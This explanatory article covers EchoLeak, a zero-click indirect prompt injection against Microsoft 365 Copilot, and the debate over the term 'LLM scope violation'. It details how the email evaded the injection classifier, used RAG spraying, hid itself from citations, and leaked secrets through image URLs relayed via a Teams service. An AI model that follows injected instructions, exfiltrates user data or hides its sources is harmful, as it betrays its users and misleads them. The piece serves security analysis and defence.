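# EchoLeak and the idea of an "LLM scope violation"

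## What EchoLeak was and how it worked

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft builds into Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. An outsider could obtain a company's confidential data by sending a single email to an employee who used Copilot. The attack worked once the employee asked Copilot a suitable question. The Israeli startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and made it public on June 11, 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

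Aim Labs, the research team at Aim, worked out the attack. Aim started in 2022 and sells software that monitors and protects companies' use of AI. In September 2025 Cato Networks (2025), which sells networking and security services, announced that it had bought Aim. Press reports put the price at $350 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025). Aim Labs is now called Cato AI Labs. Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from the head of the team, Ravia (2025), whose *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* sets out each step and recommends Aim's own product as a defence.

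### What Copilot reads

A large language model, the kind of program behind Copilot, writes each answer from its context, which is all the text it is given at that point: the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier messages and any documents the software has added. The model Copilot used, OpenAI's GPT-4, had no built-in information about any particular company's files, so Copilot looked them up, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to Microsoft's documentation, after the user types a question, Copilot searches the user's work data, adds what it finds to the question, sends both to the model and returns the answer to the user. The search covers the mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

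Copilot reads only what the signed-in user has permission to read. That rule keeps a junior employee from using Copilot to see the payroll, but it doesn't restrict material based on who wrote it. Employees have permission to read everything in their inbox, including messages from strangers, so a stranger's email can end up in the same context as an internal contract.

An attacker can exploit this mixture. In the earliest prompt injection attacks, users typed instructions that overrode the developer's. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so someone with no access to an assistant can still steer it by planting instructions in text it is likely to retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and applications they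 had built for the purpose. They also listed email as a delivery route and sketched an attack in which a personal assistant reads a message, gathers private data and sends it out. EchoLeak followed that outline two years later. Indirect prompt injection needs no special file format, and a plain text file is enough (Microsoft, 2025).

### One attack from start to finish

The attacker first sends a plain-text email with no attachment or malware for a scanner to find. The email's instructions read like requests to the recipient. If a language model follows them, it takes the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into a web address.

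The employee does not need to open the email, but the attack can go further only if Copilot picks it out of everything else it could retrieve. Many RAG systems turn each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the text at a point in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. They do the same with a question and fetch the texts nearest to it, so an email on one subject turns up only for questions on that subject. Aim's solution, which Ravia calls RAG spraying, was to cover many subjects in one long email. Retrieval software commonly splits such an email into chunks and gives each chunk its own embedding, so Aim wrote sections on several office topics, including onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in each.

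Aim had also considered a subtler method, although plain headings turned out to be enough. The team changed random characters in a text and used one of OpenAI's embedding models to compare the result with the original. They expected a language model to read the altered text without trouble, but its cosine similarity to the original, a score that reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, fell as low as 0.7. That was lower than the score between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. In theory, an attacker could scatter such altered copies across the whole embedding space, but doing this well requires knowing which embedding model the target uses, and Microsoft does not publish that for Copilot.

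Later, the employee asks Copilot how to apply for leave. Copilot's search finds the section on leave and puts it in the context, beside the question, the earlier conversation and any internal documents it also found. The model treats the section's instructions as part of its task. Aim named this step an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. The model picks out a secret, writes it into the address of an image and places the image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the secret to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads it in a log. The employee sees at most what looks like a broken image.

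Aim called this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't click, open or approve anything. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question close enough to the email's subjects. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* stated this explicitly, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* noted that Aim's demonstration video shows the victim typing such a question.

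Fortune, which had the story in advance, gave a different account. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot "scans the user's emails in the background", reads the attacker's message and searches internal files. Aim's account is better supported, because it agrees with Microsoft's documentation, in which the search starts only after the user has typed something. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, also put the user's question second in their five steps, right after the email arrives. The difference matters for judging the danger, because on Aim's account the attacker had to wait for the right question and could take only what was in the context of that conversation. That might still be a lot, since the context could include the whole chat history and every document Copilot had fetched.

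### The safeguards

Microsoft had several protections against such an attack. The first was its XPIA classifier, a program that tries to recognise indirect prompt injections, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reach the model. Aim got past it by wording the email as a message to its human recipient and never mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI. Wording alone often can't show whether an email is an attack, because business email is full of instructions. A request to collect some figures and pass them on is ordinary between colleagues, and becomes an attack only when a machine with access to the figures carries it out for a stranger.

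Ravia thinks detection is difficult but not impossible, and attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of realistic training examples. Microsoft classes such filters as probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. It has still kept adding them, and in July 2026 it had another in public preview, which quarantines emails containing prompt injections before they reach the mailbox, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). This filter also has to distinguish attacks from ordinary requests.

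Copilot also removed links to outside websites from the model's answers so that users couldn't click one that sent data out. The model writes in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into formatted text. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and Microsoft's filter caught the common form but missed a rarer one, which the chat window still displayed as a link. This kind of fault, in which two programs interpret the same text differently, is much older than language models. It gave Aim a working leak that needed one click. The filter had the same gap for images, and because browsers load images automatically, the leak no longer needed a click.

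Smuggling data out in a web address was not new either. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary that borrows Ravia's title, the software developer Simon Willison put the number of products with similar leaks at a dozen.

The browser was the next obstacle. A website can give the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load images and other material. Copilot's list consisted mostly of Microsoft's own sites and did not include the attacker's server. But the list allowed whole families of addresses, and one of these, under Teams, belonged to a service that fetches pictures from outside websites to make link previews. The browser requested the image from the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the service passed the request on to the attacker with the secret inside. The policy restricts which servers the browser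 contacts, but not what those servers do next. Aim had first found a comparable service in SharePoint, but there the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

The remaining safeguard was Copilot's list of the documents behind an answer, which users can check, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* An unfamiliar outside email among the sources might have made an alert employee suspicious. But Aim's email included an instruction to its recipient, on the pretext of compliance, never to refer to the email, and Copilot left it out of the list. The list was not an independent check because it depended on the same model that the email was steering.

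By contrast, the attack never bypassed Copilot's permission rules. Microsoft says these rules limit the damage from prompt injection, since the attacker can reach only what the user can reach. That limit offers little protection when the user is a senior executive, who may have access to a lot of sensitive data. Microsoft also requires a person to start or approve actions that could send content out of the company, such as sending an email. Showing an answer on the screen doesn't count as such an action, but showing one that contained the attacker's image also sent content out.

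Only part of this chain involves AI. The gap in the link filter and the permitted server that relayed requests are ordinary web weaknesses that ordinary programming can fix. The AI weakness is that the model followed a stranger's instructions because it had no reliable way to distinguish them from the user's. The classifier was meant to compensate for this weakness, which also led to the missing citation. The attack needed both kinds of weakness. The gaps in the filter would have let nothing out unless the model followed the email's instructions, and sound web defences would have kept the secret in the employee's chat window even when it did.

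A company can therefore stop a particular leak without fixing the model. Microsoft says it takes this approach, assuming that some injections will succeed and trying to build its products so that those injections do no harm. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot has since begun to strip embedded images and the rarer kind of link from outside content before the model reads it.

### From discovery to disclosure

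Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. The team found the chain in January 2025 and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft tried a first fix in April. On April 9 it also reserved a number for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (GCVE, 2025). More problems came to light in May. Microsoft finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

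Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's report both appeared on June 11. (The copy of Ravia's article on Cato's website is dated May 31, but that is not the disclosure date.) Gruss thought five months was very long for a fix of this kind and attributed it partly to the novelty of the problem, since it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain the flaw to them.

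Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, Aim knew of no one who had suffered a loss, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still reports the same. Much of this assurance comes from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to search its logs.

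It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves beforehand, because Aim has given two answers. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, an undated page for general readers, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and adds that organisations could set Copilot to ignore outside email. If the second answer is right, that setting would also have made Copilot of little use for correspondence with customers and suppliers.

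## What "LLM scope violation" means and whether it needed a name

"LLM scope violation" is Aim's name for the step of the attack in which the model follows instructions in a stranger's email and picks a secret out of the employee's data. Ravia presented it as a general technique that might also work against other assistants built on RAG. On the day of the disclosure, Simon Willison replied that the pattern was old and didn't need its own term. The two agree on nearly every fact about EchoLeak but disagree about whether a narrower category helps anyone build a defence.

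### The definition

As Ravia defines it, a scope violation occurs when an attacker's specific instructions in untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

Ravia treats text from outside the organisation as untrusted and data from inside it as trusted. Software can apply this test easily because a mail server records where a message came from, but a dishonest employee's documents also count as trusted.

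The words "specific instructions" exclude text that misleads the model without telling it to do anything. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientific paper that praises itself so that an AI reviewer will rate it too highly. The praise manipulates the model's judgement but contains no instruction, so Aim's term doesn't apply.

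The meaning of "attend" is less clear. In a language model, attention is the calculation that weighs the pieces of text in the context against one another as the model produces each word. In that sense a model always attends to its whole context, so any answer written with an outside email and an internal file in the context would count as a scope violation. Ravia presumably means something looser, that the model uses the trusted data to carry out the attacker's instructions.

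The definition doesn't require any data to leave the company. In EchoLeak the violation was complete once the model had written the secret into the image's address, so Aim's term would have applied even if Microsoft's web defences had stopped the secret from leaving.

Ravia bases this on the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its job. He argues that an email from outside should not be able to "relate to privileged data" from inside. Taken literally, that rule is stricter than his definition because it makes no exception for consent.

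### Four test cases

EchoLeak meets every condition. The email came from outside and contained instructions for the model to take the most sensitive information it could find. The employee had only asked about leave.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to check a supplier's email against an internal contract. Outside text and inside data again share a context, and the email may well contain requests, such as one to confirm a price by Friday. A sensible definition has to permit this ordinary work. Whether Aim's does depends on the meaning of "explicit consent", which Ravia doesn't explain. The workable meaning is that by requesting the comparison, the employee consents to the use of this contract for this purpose. If the email also tells Copilot to list what rival suppliers charge, the employee hasn't consented to that. Treating the general permission to read company files as consent would be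 too broad, since Copilot had that permission during EchoLeak too. Requiring approval of each document would be too narrow, because Copilot would have to stop and ask before almost every answer.

Other researchers have reached similar positions without Aim's term. Qu and colleagues let a user delegate trust to outside content, as in "follow this recipe", and treat the resulting actions as authorised only within that delegation. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that disclose private data when they call other software, separates permission to read data from permission to use it. Permission to use the data depends on its source, the purpose and the destination. Vague requests remain a problem for both approaches, because an employee who tells Copilot to "deal with this email" has arguably consented to any request in the email.

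The third case is an injected email that only makes Copilot give a false answer. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot with planted documents. A fake sales report alone didn't work, because Copilot presented it beside the genuine one and linked to both. Adding a statement that the document "trumps" others made Copilot suppress the legitimate ones. An executive who believed the result might close a profitable sales region. This is still not a scope violation, because the instructions made the model ignore trusted data instead of using it. It would become one if an outside email told Copilot to quote the genuine report with one figure altered, because the model would then be using trusted data on an attacker's instructions, even though nothing would leak.

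In the last case, instructions injected into a web page make an agent delete a file. The instructions are untrusted and the deletion does harm, but the agent needs no trusted data except perhaps the file's name. The case therefore falls outside the definition, or meets it only technically if the agent has to look up the name.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) offers a formal way to separate this case from EchoLeak. It compares an agent with a reference version that performs the same task but never obeys untrusted text. A leak that the reference version could not produce is a breach of confidentiality, and an action that it could not take is a breach of integrity. In Dongol's model, EchoLeak breaches confidentiality but not integrity, since an honest email containing the same image address would have led to the same request. An attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant,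 breached integrity but not confidentiality. A comment in a file made the assistant switch off its own approval prompts and run a command, which revealed nothing but was something the reference version would never do. The deleted file is the same kind of breach as the GitHub attack.

Dongol found that restricting an agent to an approved web address can prevent leaks, but an injection can still make the agent visit that address unasked. This supports Ravia's view that defenders need finer categories than "prompt injection". However, Dongol distinguishes leaks from unwanted actions, and neither appears in Aim's definition of an "LLM scope violation".

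### Aim's argument and the stack overflow

Ravia argues that the email read like a request to a colleague, so a filter looking for prompt injections in general had little to catch. Ravia concludes that defenders need guardrails (checks that run around a model while it is in use) aimed at specific attack techniques. To build them, defenders must first describe those techniques more precisely than existing lists do. The best-known list, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, has one entry for prompt injection.

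His precedent comes from an older kind of attack. A buffer is a fixed amount of memory that a program sets aside for input. If the program doesn't check the input's length, an attacker can send too much, and the excess overwrites the memory next to the buffer. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Ravia uses "stack overflow" to mean a buffer overflow on the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. (The term can also mean that a program has run out of stack space, which is a different fault.) The stack also holds return addresses, which record where the program should continue when a function ends. An attacker who overwrites a return address can make the program run the attacker's own code.

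In the late 1990s Cowan, Pu and colleagues described a defence specific to this attack in *StackGuard*. Their modified compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, places a value called a canary next to each return address. Before a function ends, the program checks the canary and shuts down if it has changed. An overflow writes bytes in sequence, so an attacker can hardly reach the return address without damaging the canary. Random values make the canary hard to guess. The change took fewer than a hundred lines of code and stopped the existing attacks the team tried, although in one case they also had to recompile a shared library.

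The history partly supports Ravia. Cowan and colleagues used "stack smashing" as an established name and cited several earlier descriptions of it, so the narrower category came before the defence. The defence also fitted the category closely. Tim Newsham (1997) pointed out on a security mailing list that the defence protected only the return address and left programs open to overflows elsewhere in memory. A defence can still be valuable if it stops only one sub-type.

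But the canary worked because a stack overflow had a known location to guard, and the attacker could reach it only by writing through the neighbouring memory. A scope violation has no obvious counterpart to either condition. The closest thing Ravia offers is what he calls the core red flag, the instruction in Aim's email to take the most sensitive information from the document, the context or previous messages. A filter could look for outside emails that refer to material beyond their own contents, but a supplier who writes "please check this against our contract" does that too, so the filter would face much the same difficulty as Microsoft's XPIA classifier.

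Ravia says that Aim has developed a real-time guardrail against scope violations and that existing public guardrails don't stop them. The article doesn't explain how Aim's guardrail detects a violation or give any test results. Aim also had a commercial reason to present the problem as new, since it was selling the guardrail.

### Willison's objection

Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already known from other products, and doubted that the step Aim had singled out was a new pattern or needed its own term. He reasoned that a model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and by then cannot take account of where each one came from. An instruction in an email can therefore make the model use a contract elsewhere in the context, just as the user's own instruction can. On this view, prompt injection has always allowed access to trusted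 data.

The record supports Willison on novelty. Greshake and colleagues had sketched an email attack of this kind in 2023. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), published five days after his comment on EchoLeak, lists fourteen earlier cases of data theft through prompt injection, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. One of them involved Microsoft Copilot in August 2024. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had also shown that planted text could stop Copilot from citing its sources, a trick that Aim's email used too.

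Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, has no general objection to new terms. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he described coining terms as a hobby, but said that people guess what a new term means instead of looking it up. Many now think "prompt injection" means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing. "LLM scope violation" could also be misread, because it suggests that the assistant exceeded its permissions, whereas Copilot stayed within them throughout EchoLeak.

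Ravia had already conceded much of Willison's case. He says that EchoLeak relates to three entries on OWASP's list and is best classified as indirect prompt injection. He claims only that this classification is too broad to guide a defence, and Willison's point about tokens doesn't refute that. Similarly, stack overflows have the same cause as other buffer overflows, but stack canaries were still a useful defence against them.

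### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and he repeated the comparison in his comment on EchoLeak. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a carelessly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. In both attacks, Willison argues, the developer has combined trusted instructions with untrusted input. The security writer Bruce Schneier had grouped buffer overflows with these attacks a year earlier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, because they also cause a computer to treat data as commands.

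David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on December 8, 2025. Developers who think of prompt injection as another SQL injection may expect a reliable fix that doesn't exist. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the visitor's input separately, so that it never treats the input as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and there may never be a way to make it reliably keep commands and data apart.

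Willison and David C disagree less than their titles suggest, because Willison's comparison concerns the cause of prompt injection and David C's objection concerns the cure. Willison also says that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably, and he dismisses filters that catch 95 or even 99 per cent of attacks, since attackers keep trying until something works. David C's warning applies at least as well to Aim's analogy with the stack overflow. He lists buffer overflows with SQL injection among the faults that engineers can fix by separating data from instructions, and readers who accept Aim's analogy may likewise expect someone to invent an equivalent of the stack canary for EchoLeak.

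### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an older idea from computer security, and Ravia's second analogy also leads to that idea.

On Unix systems, a program normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, but some tasks need more. For example, users must be able to change their own passwords without being free to edit the file that stores everyone's. The system therefore marks the password program as "suid" (set user ID), so it runs with its owner's permissions, usually the administrator's. Anyone who can trick such a program into doing something else can use those permissions. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges and the model to a suid program that fetches protected data for it. The comparison is apt, except that a suid program can be small and tightly limit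 what it accepts, while Copilot's model takes requests in ordinary language on any subject.

Norm Hardy described this kind of trick in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had one authority from the system and another from the user, and had no way to keep them separate. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the user could not have sent the debugging output to a file they had no right to change.

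In EchoLeak, the confused deputy was Copilot, which used the employee's access on a stranger's behalf. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had applied the concept to Copilot ten months before Aim's disclosure, for both false answers and leaks. The concept also covers the case of the deleted file, since the agent uses its owner's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the web page. The older term covers three of the four test cases, while Aim's clearly covers one.

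It also suggests a remedy. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's access. Ravia's remark about least privilege amounts to nearly the same rule, so he and Willison agree more about the remedy than about the term.

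Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes a system rather than an attack, one that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to send data out. A designer can check for the combination before anyone has attacked, and removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing the data. Aim's definition covers the first two but not the third, which Willison says is usually the easiest to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* combines the trifecta with the confused deputy. It traces EchoLeak to untrusted text that controls a party with both access to confidential data and an unrestricted way to send data out.

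The trifecta has limits too. Willison says it covers only data theft, so an agent that deletes files on a stranger's orders is a separate problem. A designer also has to recognise every route by which data can leave, and EchoLeak's route was an image URL that passed through a Microsoft service.

### A defence for the narrower problem

Reddy and Gujral propose the best candidate for a defence that fits Aim's category. They would sort documents into tiers by trust and answer each question from a single tier, using internal sources by default and outside content only when the user asks for it. Under that rule, a question about leave would never have brought a stranger's email into the context. If the employee did ask about outside email, an injection could still produce a false answer, but the context would contain no internal documents to steal. The rule would stop scope violations without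 stopping prompt injection in general, much as the canary stopped one kind of overflow.

Reddy and Gujral reasoned this out but ran no experiments. The rule would also have to cover the chat history, which may hold secrets from earlier answers. And the rule gives no protection when an employee asks for the supplier's email and the contract together, because that task requires both tiers.

Other designs enforce limits on data without keeping it apart in this way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software outside the model that consults ownership labels, such as an email's sender or a document's access list, before it lets data go anywhere. Software can observe where the data is going, which is what this design checks, but nobody can reliably see from outside whether a model has "attended" to something. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) places such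 designs in a line of work that sorts inputs by source. That work includes an earlier proposal by Willison, in which the model that reads untrusted text cannot call tools. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in the same tradition, was already public in April 2025, two months before Aim published its term.

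## How the disclosure was received

Fortune published its exclusive on the morning of June 11, 2025, the day Aim released its research. The headline quoted Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, as saying "I would be terrified". Gruss was describing how he would feel if he led a company that was introducing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. He also said that EchoLeak came from a basic design flaw like those in 1990s software, and that every Fortune 500 company he knew was terrified of deploying agents. Aim stood to gain from this fear because it was offering temporary protection to clients with such agents.

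In a calmer public statement, a Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the problem before it affected customers, said Microsoft had already updated its products, and promised further layers of defence. According to Gruss, Microsoft had told Aim in private that the finding was "super groundbreaking for them", but the public statement did not describe it in similar terms.

Some retellings went further than Fortune's. *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, by Kundu on the technology site TechSpot, reported that many Fortune 500 companies were "super afraid" and were now re-evaluating their plans for agents. Gruss had used those words to explain why most companies had not yet widely adopted agents, not to describe a reaction to EchoLeak, which most of those companies could only just have heard of.

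Outside experts disagreed about how surprising EchoLeak was. In SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Tim Erlin of the security firm Wallarm said that anyone who hadn't expected something like this hadn't been paying attention, although the specific technique might have been hard to predict. In the same article, Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar warned of serious implications for NATO, governments and hospitals. Seker also adopted Aim's vocabulary, saying that any RAG-based agent that handles untrusted input alongside internal data is vulnerable to "scope violations".

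### A technique, a flaw or a class of flaws

The meaning of Aim's term shifted as it spread. Ravia introduces it as a new exploitation technique, something an attacker does, but elsewhere in the same article he calls it a threat and writes of "LLM scope violation vulnerabilities". Infosecurity Magazine kept "exploitation technique" and explained it as a new type of indirect prompt injection. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* used the term for the flaw in Copilot. CyberInsider's *EchoLeak exploit enables silent data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot* used it for "a novel class of AI-specific flaws", and a United Nations University blog post, *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, had a similar phrase.

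If the scope violation was a flaw in Copilot, Microsoft had removed it by June. But if it is a technique or a class of vulnerability, Microsoft had closed only one route by which it could do harm, and other products might still be exposed. Aim took the broader view, but had demonstrated the attack only on Copilot.

Fortune's explanation introduced a different error. Goldman described a class of flaws in which someone tricks the model into accessing or exposing data "beyond what it's authorized or intended to handle", which violates its "scope" of permissions. But Copilot was authorised to read everything it read during EchoLeak, because the employee was. Aim's definition depends on who gave the instruction and whether the user consented. A security team that followed Fortune's version would check Copilot's permissions and find nothing wrong. Goldman's "or intended" comes closer, since nobody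 intended Copilot to collect secrets for an attacker. SiliconANGLE's description, "leaking information beyond its intended context", avoids the mistake about permissions but makes a leak part of the definition, which Aim did not.

### The claim to be first

Most outlets led with the claim that this was the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. Aim had made several versions of the claim, some much easier to defend than others. Ravia's summary calls EchoLeak the "first known zero-click AI vulnerability". A narrower version further down is that EchoLeak is, "as far as we know", the first vulnerability in a major AI application that needs no specific user interaction and causes concrete damage. The most detailed version, in the questions and answers at the end, adds that the attack depends at its core on an AI weakness and doesn't restrict what data the attacker can take. TechRepublic's *First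 Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* kept the limit to major applications, which many other outlets dropped.

Ravia made the boldest claim, concluding on Cato's website that EchoLeak is the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could weaponise. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the same passage in June 2025 with "a novel practical attack" in place of "the first practical attack". The milder wording is right, because the security researcher Rehberger had collected working attacks on commercial products in *Trust No AI* (2024), six months before Aim's disclosure. He had leaked data from eleven of these products through automatically loaded images, the same method EchoLeak used. The eleven included ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and three Microsoft products (Bing Chat, Azure AI and GitHub Copilot Chat). Rehberger called this one of the most common security flaws in LLM applications.

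In February 2024 Rehberger had found an earlier way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also began with an email containing a prompt injection. The injected instructions made Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and put it into a link in invisible characters. The main difference from EchoLeak was that the victim had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

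Willison had this history in mind when he wrote of a dozen products with similar leaks. But his one-sentence description of the pattern ends with the data leaving "when that link is clicked", and Aim was proudest that EchoLeak needs no click. He did call EchoLeak an "extended" variant.

Aim Security described EchoLeak's novelty more carefully in its text than in its headlines. It said earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or severely limited what the attacker could steal. EchoLeak had neither limitation, and it also got past four defences in a single attack. Each of its parts had precedents, but the combination was a real advance on the 2024 attack. It is harder to establish whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind, because Rehberger's list of eleven products records how the data got out but not what each victim had to do beforehand.

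### The case study by Reddy and Gujral

In September 2025 Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, published their case study, whose subtitle presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click prompt injection to work against an AI product in everyday use. It later appeared in a symposium series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The paper uses Aim's term and extends it, describing the attack as a "novel form of privilege escalation" in which an outsider makes Copilot retrieve data it should never expose.

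Reddy and Gujral say that before EchoLeak people largely regarded such attacks as theoretical, "with no confirmed real-world breaches". They argue that EchoLeak established prompt injection as a practical danger. But nobody has confirmed a breach through EchoLeak either, as they themselves report. EchoLeak is therefore not proof if proof requires a victim, and it was not the first proof if a working demonstration against a live product is enough, since Rehberger had already given many. The paper's reference list includes neither Rehberger nor Willison, which may explain why the earlier demonstrations looked theoretical. The paper also says that Microsoft issued "emergency patches", which is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, where the fix arrives four months after Aim's report.

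The paper contains no new evidence about the attack. Reddy and Gujral state that they worked only from public information, "did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments", and had to infer some of their conclusions because Microsoft's filters are proprietary. That is a reasonable basis for a case study, but one passage implies that they did run tests. A table uses ticks and crosses to show whether each of eight defences works against each of six parts of the attack. They call this mapping theoretical in the caption, but write in the main text that a tick means full coverage "in our tests".

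The stated limits are more credible than the reference to tests, because the caption is consistent with them and some of the table's entries don't look like experimental results. According to the table, separating trusted from untrusted text stops the scope violation but not the final leak. But a model that never picked out the secret would have nothing to leak, so the two entries fit together only if Reddy and Gujral judged separately whether the defence blocks each step. The ticks are therefore better read as predictions. Reddy and Gujral said they planned to build an open-source imitation of Copilot on which others could test these predictions.

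### The official record

Microsoft's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities describes EchoLeak in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The entry also classifies the flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software faults. Microsoft first chose CWE-77, command injection, which still appears in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. On February 20, 2026, Microsoft switched to CWE-74, injection, according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CWE-74 is a broader category, whereas Ravia had asked for finer ones.

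Neither type fits well. The full name of CWE-74 refers to a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text that one component passes to another. A quotation mark in a database command can be such an element, and a program can make it harmless. Aim's email needed only ordinary English, not special characters, to take control of the model.

The severity scores caused more confusion. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and TechRadar and others repeated that figure. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, rated it 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from eight inputs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official records, lists both ratings in full.

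Microsoft and NIST agree on six of the eight inputs. The attack works over a network, is not complex, and requires neither privileges nor user interaction. It has a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability. They disagree about scope, which Microsoft rated "changed" and NIST rated "unchanged". They also disagree about the impact on integrity, meaning the attack's power to alter data, which Microsoft rated low and NIST rated none.

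CVSS combines a figure for how easy an attack is with a figure for its impact. The first is 3.9 in both ratings. NIST's impact figure is 3.6, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft's is 4.7, and because Microsoft marked the scope as changed, the formula multiplies the total by 1.08, which gives 9.3. Changing only the scope in NIST's rating would raise its score to 8.6, and changing only the integrity rating would raise it to 8.2. Both differences therefore contribute to the gap, scope more than integrity.

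In CVSS, the scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority, as when a program escapes from a virtual machine and attacks the computer that hosts it. Aim's use of "scope" is unrelated and concerns which data an email may cause a model to use. EchoLeak can therefore be an LLM scope violation even though NIST rated its CVSS scope as unchanged.

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) gives NIST's stated reason for disagreeing with Microsoft's EchoLeak rating as "Unclear if Scope change occurs", and notes that nobody had identified a security boundary being crossed. This leaves open whether the CVSS scope changed, and doesn't reject Aim's idea. NIST gave the same reason for eleven other Microsoft flaws in that report, and accepted none of Microsoft's "changed" ratings there. It doesn't refuse such ratings on principle, since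 in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2025) it changed another organisation's rating from "unchanged" to "changed" because it had identified a boundary crossing. Most of the difference between the two EchoLeak ratings comes from a general disagreement between Microsoft and NIST about how much a vendor has to show, and has little to do with AI.

NIST's integrity rating is better supported if integrity means whether the attacker could alter stored data, since EchoLeak copied secrets and changed no files. Microsoft may have been counting the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer. Aim's claim of a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity goes well beyond either rating.

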